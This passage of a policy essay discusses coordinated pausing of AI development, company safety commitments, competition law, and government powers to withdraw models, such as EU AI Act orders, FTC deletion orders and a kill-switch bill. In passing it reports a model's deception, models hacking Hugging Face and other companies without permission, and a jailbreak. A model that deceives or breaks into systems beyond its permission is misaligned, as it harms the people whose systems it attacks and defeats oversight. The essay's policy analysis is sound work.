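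These cases are good evidence that one company can delay a risky product by a few weeks or drop one it doesn't need, but poor evidence that it would withdraw a popular, profitable capability while its rivals kept selling it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers is closer to that kind of withdrawal, but it followed lawsuits from bereaved families.

### Proposals for stopping together

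Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme for AI developers to use when tests reveal a dangerous capability:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test new models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. Depending on the danger, this could mean releasing the model, using it inside the company or training more models like it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause related work too.
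4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed. Or the law could require the tests and the pause.

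The third step is meant to solve the problem in the payoff table, since a company that pauses no longer loses customers to a rival. But it also gives every company a reason not to look too hard for danger, because a failed test stops its own work and everyone else's. A shared auditor would help if developers couldn't choose which models to submit.

A joint pause also makes more sense for dangers that rivals' models are likely to share. If one company's model becomes good enough at hacking to attack well-defended networks, its rivals' models are probably close behind. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, by contrast, may have come from something in OpenAI's own training. Google and Anthropic would have had good reason to check their models for the same fault, but less reason to stop work if they didn't find it.

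#### What the companies have agreed so far

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Each company also judges whether it has crossed its own thresholds, so the promises don't commit the companies to pause together.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The agreement covers the warning in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but not the pause. The draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which Anthropic began after the Fable 5 dispute, might help companies agree on how serious a warning is.

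Some companies have meanwhile made their individual promises more conditional. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it would have to say so publicly and check that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That worry is reasonable, but either company in the payoff table could make the same argument about the other.

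### Would an agreement break competition law?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to sell less. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. If the three leading AI companies agreed to withhold their best models, customers would have less choice, prices might rise, and a smaller company that had joined the agreement might lose its chance to overtake them. Alaga and Schuett treat competition law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

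Good intentions aren't a sufficient defence. In the 1970s an American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

A European decision is more encouraging. In 1997 nearly all the companies that made or imported washing machines in Europe told the European Commission that they had agreed to stop selling the least energy-efficient ones. In 1999 the Commission decided that the agreement restricted competition but allowed it because it would save electricity and reduce pollution. This is about as close as competition law has come to approving a joint withdrawal. However, European law requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. People who bought the better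 machines got much of their money back through lower bills. It would be harder to show that consumers benefit enough from an AI withdrawal, because many of the people it protects would not be customers.

Companies can also reduce the legal risk in other ways:

- Each company can decide for itself. OpenAI announced that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and any rival could lawfully have read the news and delayed its own model, as long as they hadn't arranged it between them.
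- They can share technical details of a danger without discussing prices, customers or release dates.
- They can ask first. The US Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan.
- A government can order the pause, so that the companies don't need an agreement.

If the companies have all promised to obey an outside auditor, a court may still treat that promise as an agreement between competitors, which limits how much the auditor helps.

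Flash's retirement avoided most of these difficulties because Adobe decided to stop supporting its own product, and the browser makers then followed a shared deadline. No single company can end support across the industry for a skill that every large model learns.

Barez also saw a danger that companies would use outside evaluators to shape regulation for their own benefit, but he thought there was real momentum towards a slowdown and an agreement among the leading developers. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, was more sceptical. He told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and he wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

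### Ordering a company to withdraw a model

Governments already have some powers to do this. They differ in who decides, what evidence that authority needs and whether the company can appeal:

| Power | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | Company documents and the Commission's own tests | The EU's courts |
| US deletion orders | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), usually in a settlement | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | A federal appeals court, if the company contests the case |
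| US export controls | Commerce Department | Its own assessment of the risk to national security | Very limited |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That month the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a press article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

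The Commission would normally start by asking for documents. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of independent scientists issues a warning, it can test the model itself. It can then discuss the problem with the company, which may offer binding commitments. If that fails, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

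The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harsher measure, though the Act doesn't say so. The company normally has a right to respond before the Commission issues an order. It can also challenge the order in court, but the order stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

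#### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has made several companies, mostly small ones, delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly asking many of them. A 2021 settlement required it to destroy the resulting models within 90 days and confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face recognition systems built from its customers' images, after false matches had led staff to accuse innocent shoppers.

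These orders go further than switching a product off, because they also forbid the company to keep the weights. But they penalize companies for how they obtained data or treated customers. If a model trained on lawfully obtained data turned out to be good at hacking, such an order would not obviously apply unless the model's maker had misled people about its safety.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in August that Congress should pass it this year because commercial models were already hacking other companies without permission.

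As described here, the bill requires a company to have a working switch but lets the company decide when to use it. For an official to order a shutdown, the law would also have to name that official, set the standard of evidence and provide an appeal. The switch would still be useful, because a company that has never practised a shutdown may not manage one quickly. It would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

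### Who should be able to give the order?

Much of the case for compulsion comes from the payoff table. An order that applies to both companies gives each of them 0 instead of −3, and neither has to trust the other. It also takes account of the victims of a break-in, whom the table leaves out because they don't appear in either company's accounts. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said nobody would ask whether the maker should sell such a car, and he saw no reason for a lower standard for an AI agent.

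Baronchelli also acknowledged that the public information didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Officials will often lack that information in the first days after an alarm, and they have reasons to be too cautious. People will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, but few will notice the useful work that a needless ban stopped. The order against Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals but took the model away from everyone, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about the importance of the finding behind it. A government could also use a broad power against a company it disliked, or one whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers.

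Broad powers might also make companies more secretive. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because OpenAI's head of safety systems described them to reporters. If any such admission could lead to an order against OpenAI's other models, its lawyers would probably advise saying less or testing less. Mandatory outside testing would reduce this problem, though the testers would need access to models before release.

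Most of these objections are stronger against an open-ended order than against a short one. A law could let officials suspend a model for a short period, such as ten days, and require independent test results and published reasons before any extension. It could also require officials to consider narrower measures first, such as disconnecting one tool or blocking one type of request. Ten days would have given the government time to examine the jailbreak in Fable 5, which was offline for 19 days. Customers would still have lost the model without warning, but they would have known when the government had to justify extending the suspension.
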